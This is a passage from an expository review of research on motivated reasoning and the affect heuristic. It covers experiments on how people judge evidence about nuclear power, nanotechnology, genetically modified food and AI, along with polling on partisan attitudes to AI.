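The economist Michael Thaler dealt with this problem in *The Fake News Effect* (2022) by using messages that should not lead a Bayesian to update. Participants in his experiment answered factual questions with numbers. For each question, they gave the median of their beliefs, meaning a guess they considered equally likely to be too high or too low.

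They were then told that the true answer was above, or below, their guess. This message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants had to judge how likely it was that the message came from True News.

Suppose the enthusiastic teacher took part, guessed that the tutor had raised marks by four points, and received the message that the gain was larger. The teacher thinks the gain is equally likely to be above or below four points. True News would send this message if the gain was above four points and Fake News would send it if the gain was below, so the teacher should give each a 50% chance of sending it. The likelihood ratio is 1:1, and the teacher can't tell from the message which source sent it. Every participant is therefore in the same position as the undecided reader in the table, whose trust in the study did not change.

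In Thaler's model, a person who receives message x judges the odds that it came from True News (T) and not Fake News (F) as follows:

$$\log \frac{P(T \mid x)}{P(F \mid x)} = \log \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} + \log \frac{P(x \mid T)}{P(x \mid F)} + \varphi \left[ m(T,x) - m(F,x) \right].$$

Here m measures how much the person would like the message to have come from each source, and φ measures how susceptible they are to such wishes. The experiment makes the middle term zero. If people still trust welcome messages more than unwelcome ones, the last term is the likely reason.

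Thaler recruited about 1,000 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Nine topics were politically charged, including crime under President Obama, refugees and violence, gun laws, and racial discrimination in the labour market. On these topics, participants thought messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages against it (standard error 0.6 points). The effect was larger among stronger partisans and statistically significant for eight of the nine topics individually. On three neutral topics, participants' trust in messages fell between their trust in favourable and unfavourable political messages. A preregistered replication with new participants a year later confirmed the main findings.

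The effect is real but moderate. If people's trust was 54.5% for welcome messages and 45.5% for unwelcome ones, the motive multiplied the odds by about 1.2. That would raise an honest reader's belief in the tutor from 25% to 29%, well below the 57% in the worked example.

The messages still did some harm. People's errors tended to lie in the direction they favoured, so they often welcomed false messages that reinforced those errors. On the political topics, participants trusted these false messages more than true ones that would have corrected them. They were also more likely to revise their guesses away from the average guess than towards it, even though the messages gave them no reason to revise at all.

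Thaler considered whether participants had misunderstood the task. Even if some thought that Fake News sent random messages instead of false ones, they should still have learned nothing, because a random message would also be equally likely to say "above" or "below". People with lopsided beliefs might have reported something other than their median, but Thaler found that these people did not account for the results.

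Earlier experiments mostly gave people partly informative messages. People tend to underreact to such information, good or bad, which makes a small effect of motive hard to detect. Of eight such experiments that Thaler cites, three found that people responded more to good news than to bad, and five did not.

Even Thaler's design cannot detect a motive that affects only a person's prior. Someone with such a motive would start with a guess that was too favourable, then respond to the message as a Bayesian would. The 9-point gap therefore shows an additional distortion in how people respond to the message. Another limitation, which Little and Nunnari (2025) raise in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, is that real information rarely states whether the truth lies above or below one's own guess. A newspaper report on an AI tutor, for example, has no agreed likelihood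 ratio.

### Giving people a motive at random

Researchers can use more realistic information if they control who has the motive. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, says scholars now mostly agree that motives need to be manipulated experimentally, but argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. If researchers flip a coin to decide which teachers have a reason to want the tutor to work, the two groups should on average have the same prior beliefs and the same trust in any study. A difference in their conclusions must come from what the coin flip changed.

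A study by Bolsen and colleagues, which Druckman and McGrath describe, came close to telling the two apart. Participants read about a US energy law passed in 2007, and some learned that Democrats or Republicans had endorsed it. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their party affiliation and others that they would have to justify their position on the law. The rest received neither instruction. Those who expected to justify their position judged the law on the facts and ignored the endorsements. Without that instruction, people supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. But asking people to justify their party affiliation may have encouraged them to show support for their party.

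Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received information. A Bayesian should reach the same belief from the same information, whatever its order. But if a motive distorts how people read, their beliefs should depend on whether they had the motive before reading.

Their first experiment involved 1,500 Americans and six real ballot propositions, such as one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. Participants saw politicians from one party endorsing a proposition and politicians from the other opposing it, and they read a reason for or against it. They rated reasons that matched their initial opinion about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, which resembles the classic evidence for biased assimilation. Endorsements from their own party also influenced them strongly. A stricter test of motivated reasoning compared the effect of these endorsements when people saw them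 before the reason and when they saw them afterwards. The effect was no larger when the endorsements came first, so this test found no evidence of motivated reasoning.

In the second experiment, Little and Nunnari randomly chose whether each participant would argue for or against a proposition. Among people who learned their side after reading four pieces of information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side before reading, the gap was nearly 12 points.

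An unplanned analysis suggested that about half of the extra gap opened up while people were reading. Some of the rest may have arisen because people who knew their side early could shift their opinion twice, once on learning their side and again when writing their argument, whereas the others learned their side and wrote their argument at the same time. The teacher who argued for the tutor before seeing any results is in a similar position to those who knew their side early.

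Other researchers have randomly assigned financial stakes instead of sides in an argument. Both kinds of experiment measure the average effect of a motive on a group. They cannot show whether a particular teacher, who chose their own side long ago, is reasoning from a wish or from prior beliefs.

### Watching how people search

A record of how someone searched for evidence can reveal more about them, but it needs careful interpretation. Suppose the honest enthusiast, who starts at 80%, will stop reading about the tutor once they are 90% sure either way. Evidence of 2.25:1 in favour is enough to reach that point, but it would take evidence of 36:1 against to make them 90% sure that the tutor doesn't help. They will therefore tend to stop soon after good news and keep reading after bad news, even if they have no wish for the tutor to work.

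The same objection applies to the saliva test described earlier, in which people waited longer for the paper to turn green if green meant they were healthy. Most people have good reason to expect that they don't have a dangerous enzyme deficiency, so they might have waited longer because they expected the paper to change colour, as well as because they hoped it would.

A record of someone's analysis is better evidence of motivated reasoning when it includes a step that no prior belief could justify. Suppose a teacher checks whether a new classroom technology raised scores on the exam that the school chose in advance, and finds no gain. The teacher then tries three other tests and tells the staff meeting only about the one that showed an improvement. A strong prior belief in the technology might be a good reason to doubt the first exam, but not to hide its result. People rarely keep a full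 record of the analyses they tried, although AI agents that analyse data can leave one for researchers to inspect.

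## What did experiments on earlier technologies find?

In studies going back to the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate the risks and benefits of technologies such as pesticides, X-rays and nuclear power. The higher people rated the benefits, the lower they tended to rate the risks. People saw vaccines and antibiotics as very beneficial and not very risky, and food additives as risky and not very beneficial.

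### One feeling behind two ratings

The pattern is odd because actual risks and benefits probably rise together, if anything. Governments tend to ban technologies that are both dangerous and useless, whereas very useful ones may be dangerous or safe. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, attribute the pattern to the affect heuristic. Someone who dislikes the thought of nuclear power can use that dislike to judge both its risks and its benefits, without knowing anything about accident rates or electricity output.

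This differs from motivated reasoning because it doesn't require wanting a particular conclusion. A person may want the correct answer but rely on a feeling because that is easier than weighing the facts.

The pattern could also have arisen without feeling, if people worked out whether each technology was good on balance and then gave that answer to both questions. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would have less time for such calculations and would rely more on feeling. If feeling caused the pattern, time pressure should strengthen it.

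Researchers asked 54 first-year psychology students in Australia, mostly women, to rate 23 items ranging from bicycles to chemical plants. Some students could take as long as they liked. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock counting down on the screen and a beep if they ran out of time.

The researchers first calculated the correlation between each student's own risk and benefit ratings, leaving out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were so extreme. The average was −0.45 for the hurried students and −0.33 for the others, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They then calculated the correlation across students for each item. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, the correlation was −0.71 under pressure and about zero without it, and for nuclear power it was −0.30 and −0.07. Mobile phones showed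 a slight difference in the opposite direction.

In the second experiment, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, which the texts presented as either high or low. A student who judged risks and benefits separately would have had no reason to change the rating the text did not address.

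One group read that nuclear power had a good safety record, that every plant had a federal regulator on site, and that the accident at Three Mile Island had harmed nobody's health. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. The researchers tested four kinds of text on each of three technologies. In ten of the twelve comparisons, the rating that the text did not address moved as they had predicted. The exceptions were the texts that played down the benefits of nuclear power and of food preservatives.

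The results varied a lot around the averages. Only half of the texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and otherwise stayed the same. So the full predicted pattern appeared in fewer than a quarter of all cases.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 adults in the United States and Britain, using the original texts and a plan they had registered in advance. The effect held for three of the four kinds of text:

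| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their rating of its benefit but did not see it as riskier. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news about risk may stir stronger feelings than news about benefit. Alternatively, people may know that technologies of little use are rarely very dangerous, and this knowledge may have cancelled out the effect of feeling worse about the technology.

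Information about risk caused the two largest changes, which were both in judged benefit. By the same process, a head teacher who learns that an AI tutor has leaked pupils' data might start to think it also teaches badly.

It is still uncertain whether feeling causes the effect, because neither team showed that the texts changed people's feelings and that those feelings then changed the ratings. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would make the two questions nearly the same. The question in Oregon was about benefit "to US society as a whole", which also gave people a fair reason to count accidents against the benefits. People in a better mood showed a stronger link between the two ratings, which is some evidence that feeling plays a role. But the researchers only measured mood and did not change it, so something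 else about cheerful people could explain the stronger link.

The link between perceived risks and benefits is fairly robust. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found it whether people rated the two together or separately, and in health, economic and social matters.

### Values and nanotechnology

Most people already have some feeling about nuclear power, but researchers could study reactions to nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, among people who had barely heard of it. In December 2006 Berkeley, California, became the first place in the United States to regulate nanotechnology. The city's hazardous waste director had first heard of it when a university proposed to build a laboratory, and responded with a list of questions, starting with what a nanoparticle was.

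That same month, a team led by the law professor Dan Kahan surveyed about 1,850 American adults. The results appeared in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), with more detail in two working papers. About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. In this group, 81% had previously heard little or nothing about it, but 89% were willing to say whether its benefits would outweigh its risks. A majority (53%) thought the benefits would be greater.

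In *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues also asked people to rate how nanotechnology made them feel, from "very bad" to "very good". These ratings predicted people's opinions of nanotechnology about twice as well as how much they had already heard about it. Adding the ratings to a statistical model raised the share of variation in opinions that it explained from 18% to 29%. Kahan and colleagues conclude that feelings drove the opinions. However, someone who has just decided that a technology will do more good than harm would presumably also report feeling good about it, so the opinion may have come first.

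The remaining 350 or so participants read two more paragraphs, in random order. One listed possible benefits, including stain-resistant clothing, faster computers, better treatments for disease and cheaper energy. The other explained that research on the risks was inconclusive, but that some materials might be harmful to inhale or damaging to the environment, and that invisible monitoring devices might threaten privacy and national security.

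Kahan and colleagues had used two questionnaires to measure what they call cultural worldviews. Individualists want people to secure their own well-being without collective interference, while communitarians want society to guarantee everyone's basic needs. Hierarchs think rights and duties should differ by characteristics such as class and gender, and egalitarians disagree. The researchers expected individualists and hierarchs to view nanotechnology more favourably as they learned about it, because both tend to dismiss claims that industry is dangerous. Such claims could justify restrictions on markets, which individualists dislike, and hierarchs see the claims as attacks on people in authority. The researchers expected communitarians and egalitarians to become more worried, because both tend to see industry as a source of selfishness and inequality.

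The table shows average opinions on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks).

| Participants | Definition only | Definition and balanced text |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
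| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |

The balanced text made no difference on average, but it made some people keener on nanotechnology and others less keen. Among people who read only the definition, egalitarian communitarians were slightly keener than hierarchical individualists. Among those who read the balanced text, hierarchical individualists were keener by 0.24 points.

That gap is small on a scale from 1 to 4, and most of these groups still leaned slightly towards benefit. Splitting 350 readers into four combinations of worldviews also leaves fewer than 90 in each on average. The difference between hierarchs and egalitarians was statistically weak, and individualism seems to have mattered more. Among both hierarchical and egalitarian communitarians, those who read the text scored 0.16 points lower than those who did not.

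### Did identity cause the split?

Kahan and colleagues attribute such splits partly to people's loyalty to groups. In their account, people more readily believe those who share their idea of a good life, and are reluctant to hold factual beliefs that would set them apart from those people and make them lose friendship or support. Identity-protective cognition is a form of motivated reasoning in which people assess evidence so as to stay in line with their group and keep their place in it. The technology itself may hardly matter. For example, a member of an environmental group who decides that nanotechnology is safe will have almost no effect on whether companies develop it, but may strain some friendships.

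The experiment did not test this motive directly. Participants answered an online survey about a subject their friends probably had no view on, and the text did not link either paragraph to any group. Participants may have been protecting a more general attitude to industry, but the results also fit honest differences in belief.

The groups began with almost the same opinion of nanotechnology, so different priors about it can't explain why their opinions diverged, but they may have had different priors about warnings and promises in general. An egalitarian who remembers companies hiding the dangers of their products has a reason to take the paragraph on risks seriously, while an individualist who remembers health scares that proved unfounded has a reason to discount it. They would then be like the two teachers who reached different conclusions from the same study because one trusted it more.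 To separate this explanation from motivated reasoning, researchers would have to vary people's loyalties while keeping their trust in such claims the same.

### Does familiarity breed support?

Before this experiment, several polls had found that the few Americans who knew about nanotechnology were the most favourable to it. Some commentators inferred that the rest of the public would come to favour it as they learned more. Kahan's team found the same correlation. Of participants who had heard "some" or "a lot" about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the others.

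But when Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) randomly gave people information about nanotechnology, those who had been unfamiliar with it were no more favourable than similar people who had read only the definition. Both groups averaged 2.51. Their paper, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, also reports that people familiar with nanotechnology were less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership, pornography and gay marriage. Learning about nanotechnology is unlikely to have reduced those worries. More likely, some other characteristic led these people both to worry less and to read about new technologies.

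Individualism may help explain who had heard of nanotechnology. The researchers estimated that an otherwise average white man with a PhD and a strongly individualistic outlook had a 63% chance of being familiar with it, compared with 10% for an otherwise average African American. But this explanation is incomplete, since a hierarchical outlook on its own was associated with less familiarity, and all the characteristics together accounted for only a small part of the variation in familiarity.

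The experiment is good evidence against the claim that any accurate information will win people over. It is weaker evidence about ordinary familiarity, which may take years of reading or using a product to develop. People who choose to read about a technology may also see more good news than the participants, whose text was half about risks. If nanotechnology turned out to be very useful and fairly safe, people who knew a lot about it would have good reason to support it.

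### What do facts add to an argument?

Kahan's participants read arguments for and against nanotechnology together. In *Framing, Motivated Reasoning, and Opinions about Emergent Technologies* (a 2009 working paper, published as a journal article in 2011), Druckman and Bolsen presented the arguments separately and tested how much supporting facts strengthened them. They studied genetically modified food and carbon nanotubes, which are tiny carbon structures that can help turn sunlight into electricity.

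On election day in 2008, student pollsters stopped every third voter at polling places in northern Cook County, Illinois, and offered $5 to fill in a questionnaire. The 621 participants read a short description of each technology and rated their support for it from 1 to 7. A control group received only the description. Other groups also read an argument for or against the technology, a fact that made the same point, or a combination of the two.

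The favourable argument for nanotubes was about the cost and availability of energy, supported by the fact that nanotubes would double the efficiency of solar cells. The unfavourable argument was about health, supported by a study of mice. For genetically modified food, the favourable argument voters read was about world hunger and the unfavourable one was about biodiversity.

Each argument moved opinion in the expected direction even when it contained no facts. Voters in the control group rated nanotubes 4.82 on average. Reading only the health argument lowered this rating by 15.5% (about 0.7 points), and reading only the health fact lowered it by 18.8% (about 0.9 points). This was the largest difference in the experiment between an argument and the matching fact, but it was well within the range of chance. When voters read an argument on one side and a fact on the other, the two effects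 cancelled out.

However, voters who read both the health argument and the mouse study were significantly more negative about nanotubes than voters who read the argument alone. Adding facts to the biodiversity argument had a similar effect. Druckman and Bolsen think this came from reading two statements instead of one. They may be right, but no group read two arguments without facts, so the experiment can't show whether a second argument would have had as much effect as the facts did.

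To make the arguments credible, the researchers began them with phrases such as "Most agree". A voter who knows nothing about nanotubes might reasonably treat widespread agreement as evidence, and give it as much weight as a single study of mice. The experiment therefore showed that one fact did no better than an argument that appeared to have most people behind it, which is a narrower finding than "facts don't matter".

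Voters who knew more about science in general were more supportive of nanotubes, and those who knew more about genetically modified food were more supportive of it. Voters with more trust in science were also more supportive. Individualistic and hierarchical voters supported both technologies more than others did. This is a partial check on Kahan's results, although Druckman and Bolsen measured each outlook with a single question.

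### How first opinions affect later reading

Ten days later, Druckman and Bolsen emailed the voters and asked them to judge three new studies about each technology, one favourable, one unfavourable and one neutral. The researchers had announced this follow-up on election day, partly to encourage people to form a clear opinion. They had also tested the studies on other people, who found them all effective.

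Druckman and Bolsen predicted that supporters of a technology would rate the favourable study as more effective than opponents would, and the unfavourable one as less effective. They also expected people to read the neutral study as supporting their own view. For example, news that companies were investing in a technology could encourage its supporters and convince its opponents that the companies only wanted profits. They conclude that people who had formed clear opinions read the new facts in a biased way.

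They call this motivated reasoning, meaning a tendency to see new evidence as consistent with what one already thinks. That tendency doesn't require a wish, so it is closer to biased assimilation. A voter who read about the danger to health on election day had a reason to be more suspicious of nanotubes ten days later, and so to doubt a study that praised them. The arguments were assigned at random, but they gave voters different information, not different wishes. The follow-up result therefore fits both motivated reasoning and honest updating from different priors.

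In either case, the first thing people hear about a technology could affect how they judge later evidence. That may help whichever company or campaign group reaches them first, and perhaps help campaigners more, since unfavourable arguments had larger effects than favourable ones. But the voters came from a liberal, well-educated area. They also always answered questions about nanotubes before genetically modified food, though a small preliminary test found no sign that this order mattered.

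### How the technologies differed

The researchers chose the arguments in these experiments, so the results show which arguments can influence people, not necessarily which ones they would have raised themselves. The choices still give a fair idea of what was at stake in each case.

| Technology | Case for it | Case against it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plentiful electricity without imported oil | Accidents and radioactive waste | Judged benefit rose after people read about safety |
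| Nanotechnology | Better products, medicine and energy | Inhaled particles, invisible monitoring | The balance of benefit and risk, in opposite directions for different worldviews |
| Carbon nanotubes | Cheaper and more plentiful energy | Possible harm to health | Support, in the direction of the argument |
| Genetically modified food | Less hunger | Loss of biodiversity | Support, in the direction of the argument |

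People seem to have judged nanotechnology partly by their views of earlier technologies. The more they worried about nuclear power and global warming, the worse they felt about nanotechnology. Kahan and colleagues feared that nanotechnology could provoke the same kind of political conflict as nuclear power. Bolsen and Druckman (2015), in *Counteracting the Politicization of Science*, later found that warning people about politicisation can weaken its effects.

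Only the experiments on the affect heuristic asked about benefits separately from risks. Kahan's participants answered one question about which was greater, so a communitarian who became less favourable may have seen more danger in nanotechnology, less use for it, or both. Druckman and Bolsen mainly measured support, which also doesn't separate the two. Finucane's students rated only how "beneficial" each technology was, not any particular outcome or amount. Someone who has just read about radioactive waste may well rate nuclear power as less beneficial without changing their estimate of how much electricity it produces.

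Benefits were especially important to opinions of genetically modified food. The Illinois voters liked it less than nanotubes (an average of 3.94 compared with 4.63), and fewer were unsure about it (17% compared with 38%). *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, describes how Gaskell and colleagues used a large European opinion survey to sort people by how risky and how useful they considered such food. The largest group, 60% of respondents, saw risks but no benefits.

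The affect heuristic would predict this if most people had a bad feeling about genetically modified food. But some of them may have judged the benefits to themselves quite accurately. A crop that survives insects or cold weather helps the farmer first, and a shopper who finds the same tomatoes at the same price has gained nothing obvious.

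## Do people misread evidence about AI to fit their attitudes?

The experiments on earlier technologies, such as nanotechnology, mostly recorded opinions, which can't be checked against a correct answer. Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, avoided this problem by giving people small tables of results in which one option had clearly scored higher than the other. They ran two preregistered experiments, with 1,692 and 2,464 German adults. Some tables compared AI with humans, so people who liked or disliked AI had a reason to hope for a particular answer.

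### A table with a right answer

In the first experiment, respondents read about a survey of people who had recently applied for a resident's parking permit. One version of the table contained these numbers:

| Who processed the application | Satisfied applicants | Dissatisfied applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| AI, fully automated | 202 | 41 |

Respondents had to decide whether applicants rated the clerks or the AI better. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the survey also covered more of their applicants. The fair comparison is between the proportions who were satisfied, which were

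$$\frac{202}{202+41} \approx 83\%$$

for the AI and

$$\frac{348}{348+98} \approx 78\%$$

for the clerks. The AI therefore did better, despite having fewer satisfied applicants in total.

A reader who doesn't work out the percentages can find support for either answer. The clerks look better in the first column, by 348 to 202, but the AI looks better in the second, with 41 dissatisfied applicants to the clerks' 98. A sceptic might see the clerks ahead in the first column and stop. An enthusiast, disappointed by that column, might go on to the second and correctly conclude that the AI did better, without calculating anything. Other respondents saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better. In that version the enthusiast could stop at the first column, while the sceptic had a reason to read on.

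A control group saw the same numbers for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". People had no reason to favour either one, so this group's answers show how well people read the table when they have no preferred result.

The second experiment used two more serious subjects. One table compared self-driving cars with conventional ones by the number of test drives with a dangerous fault. In the version where the self-driving cars did better, 84% of their drives were free of such faults, compared with 75% for conventional cars. The other table compared psychiatrists with an AI program at predicting which prisoners could be released early without committing another serious crime. This table reused the numbers from the parking table. Hemesath and Tepe also tested a table about detecting tumours, but discarded the results because they had mixed up some labels.

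Before showing respondents any tables, the researchers measured their attitudes to AI with a standard questionnaire, which gives one score for positive attitudes, such as being impressed by AI, and another for negative ones, such as finding it sinister. They also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. From these responses they calculated how well the correct answer fit each respondent's views, on a scale from 0 to 1.

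### How attitudes changed the answers

The table shows how much more or less often people chose the correct answer than similar people who saw neutral labels.

| Subject | Correct overall | Effect of attitude to AI | Effect of views on regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 52% | About 20 points up if the answer was welcome, over 20 points down if unwelcome | No clear effect |
| Self-driving cars | 66% | Similarly strong | Slight and uncertain |
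| Reoffending | 61% | Down if unwelcome, no clear change if welcome | Up to 15 points down if unwelcome |

These effects are large. If about half of people read the parking table correctly under neutral labels, a swing of 20 points either way means that roughly 70% get it right when they strongly welcome the answer and 30% when they strongly dislike it. These estimates are for people at the two ends of the attitude scale, and milder attitudes made less difference. With neutral labels, attitudes to AI had no effect on how well people read the parking and car tables, so it is unlikely that the results arose because people with certain attitudes were better at percentages.

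Overall accuracy for parking permits is low, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Respondents did better on reoffending even though the numbers were identical. The people in the second experiment may have been more careful, and Hemesath and Tepe found that the results of the first experiment varied more with how long people took to answer. The wording may also have helped. The text about reoffending emphasised the prisoners who harmed someone after a favourable forecast, which would have drawn readers to the column of failures. Anyone who simply chose the smaller number in that column was right. The text about cars drew attention to dangerous faults in the same way.

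Views on regulation had weaker effects, but this depends partly on how the researchers measured those views. They had planned to combine several questions, but the answers were so loosely related that they used only the one about stricter government regulation. When they instead used a statement that each person should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, the effects were considerably stronger. For reoffending, people who agreed with this statement were better at recognising when the AI had outperformed the psychiatrists and worse at recognising the reverse.

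### Could something other than a wish explain this?

Hemesath and Tepe assigned the labels at random, but they could only measure people's attitudes. People who dislike AI may differ from others in ways that affect how they treat a study. For example, scores on the attitude questionnaire are related to personality and to general trust in other people. A distrustful respondent might suspect that a software company had paid for any study in which AI beats the clerks, but not suspect this of a comparison of two municipalities. Hemesath and Tepe suggest testing this by attributing the numbers to different sources, such as an independent scientific body or a partisan think tank.

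Another possibility is that many respondents found the arithmetic too hard and answered from what they already believed. Suppose that a proportion c of respondents work out the percentages and always answer correctly, while everyone else guesses when the labels are neutral. The proportion of correct answers would be

$$c + \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

If this comes to 52%, as it roughly did for parking permits, then c is only 4%. Now suppose that the other 96% see the labels "clerks" and "AI", and choose the option they already thought better with probability g. The proportion of correct answers becomes

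$$c + (1-c)\,g$$

when the table supports their view, and

$$c + (1-c)(1-g)$$

when it contradicts it. With g at 71%, these come to 72% and 32%. So people who never worked out the table at all could have produced the entire effect for parking permits. A person who can't make sense of some numbers and falls back on a prior may be lazy, but they aren't necessarily reasoning from a wish.

Some other results fit this explanation less well. Fewer people seem to have struggled with the car table, yet attitudes affected the answers about as strongly. For reoffending, people who fell back on their existing views should have done better than the control group when those views were right, but they did no better. They did worse only when the evidence was unwelcome, which looks more like resistance to that evidence. Respondents with more education gave more correct answers, but Hemesath and Tepe found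 no sign that education substantially changed the effect of attitudes. This last comparison is weak evidence, because education is only a rough guide to skill with percentages and the samples were small for comparing subgroups.

Difficulty may also strengthen the effect of motivation. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked people to tell true from false news on subjects such as climate change and public health. Their findings suggest that people engage in more motivated reasoning when topics are more complex. Someone who wants the clerks to win can more easily believe that they did if checking would take some effort.

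A respondent who calculated both percentages could still have had an honest reason to choose the answer they didn't support. The question above the parking table was who "performs better", and if the clerks and the AI were equally good, a gap of five percentage points between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. Someone who already strongly believed that clerks were better might therefore still choose the clerks. But the answers were about how applicants had rated the clerks and the AI, so this explanation works only if the respondent answered a slightly different question.

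Some people may have read the table correctly but given the wrong answer anyway, to protest against AI in public offices. The survey company paid respondents on its usual terms, so they presumably lost no money by answering wrongly. They had also just answered a series of questions about their feelings towards AI, which may have encouraged them to keep their answers consistent. Paying a bonus for correct answers would show how much of the effect came from people knowingly giving wrong answers, although it might also make people try harder with the arithmetic.

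The experiments are therefore good evidence that attitudes to AI affect what people report after seeing simple results, but weaker evidence that this happens because people want a particular conclusion to be true. For a city council that has tested an AI system, the effect may be much the same whatever the cause. If the council publishes the two columns of the parking table and leaves readers to work out the percentages, many will conclude what they already believed. Printing "83%" and "78%" beside the columns would at least spare them the arithmetic.

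Attitudes are also related to judgements that have no correct answer. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that either AI or humans would support a public discussion of political issues. People who saw more benefit in AI in general had higher expectations of the AI version's quality, relative to the human one, and people who saw more risk had lower expectations. Previous experience with AI made no difference to these quality ratings. Like Hemesath and Tepe, the researchers measured attitudes rather than assigning them. This result is also harder to call a bias, because someone who thinks AI is useful in general should expect it to be useful in a discussion.

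### Messages that change opinions

Several researchers have tried to change people's opinions of AI by varying what they read. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Two groups read that AI can help the environment, for example by cutting buildings' energy use, and two read that AI consumes as much electricity as some countries. In each pair, one group's text came from a scientist and the other's from a journalist. The fifth group read nothing.

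Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The group that read nothing gave an average rating of 8.5. The favourable texts raised the average by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 29.4. Whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference.

This is a substantial change from a short text, but it doesn't show that participants misread the evidence. Someone who first learns how much electricity AI uses has good reason to rate its environmental effect as worse. Participants seem to have known little about the subject, and those who read either kind of text rated themselves as less well informed than the control group did. As with Druckman and Bolsen's voters, the study varied the information participants received rather than what they wanted to be true, so the change in their average rating isn't evidence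 of motivated reasoning.

The effects on other opinions are more suggestive. People who read about AI's electricity use also became more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, and said they were less likely to use it in future. People who read about efficient buildings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription, although chatbots don't heat or cool buildings. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people group very different technologies together as "AI". The affect heuristic would also predict this, since a good or bad feeling about one use of AI could influence judgements of the others. But the favourable texts did not make people expect more from AI in their own lives or work, or increase how much they planned to use it.

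The favourable texts were mainly about buildings, while the unfavourable ones were about AI in general. This difference may explain why the favourable texts raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, while the unfavourable ones lowered it by only 6.3. It may also explain why only the unfavourable texts affected opinions about humanity as a whole.

### Do attitudes to AI follow party lines?

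In the nanotechnology experiments, Kahan and colleagues proposed that people assess evidence in a way that keeps them in line with their group. This could happen with AI only if the group has a recognisable position on it. An American who wants to remain a good Democrat has no reason to misread a table about parking permits unless Democrats are expected to support or oppose AI.

Until recently, neither major American party had a distinct position on AI. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers in two surveys from 2025, reported in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) and Eom, Mackey and colleagues' *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (2026). The gaps were larger in three polls from 2026, reported in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from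 AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

| Date of survey | Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | Pew Research Center |
| October 2025 | AI poses a high risk to society | 49% | 47% | Eom and colleagues |
| October 2025 | AI will bring society large benefits | 27% | 29% | Eom and colleagues |
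| February–March 2026 | AI will make government more effective | 17% | 32% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |

The pollsters asked different questions, so the table doesn't prove that the parties have moved apart. Some of the gap may come from the subjects the pollsters chose. A Democrat asked in early 2026 whether AI would improve the government may have been thinking of President Trump's administration as much as of the technology. Opinions about how fast AI is developing are also a poor guide to opinions about its benefits, since someone may think it is developing too fast because it works so well.

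Pew's repeated polling on the same question shows a change in how the parties view AI. Republicans were the more worried party from 2021, but the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while the Republican share fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025. If the later polls are a good guide, Democrats have since become the more worried party, and the view of AI that a loyal Republican would be expected to defend changed between 2022 and 2026.

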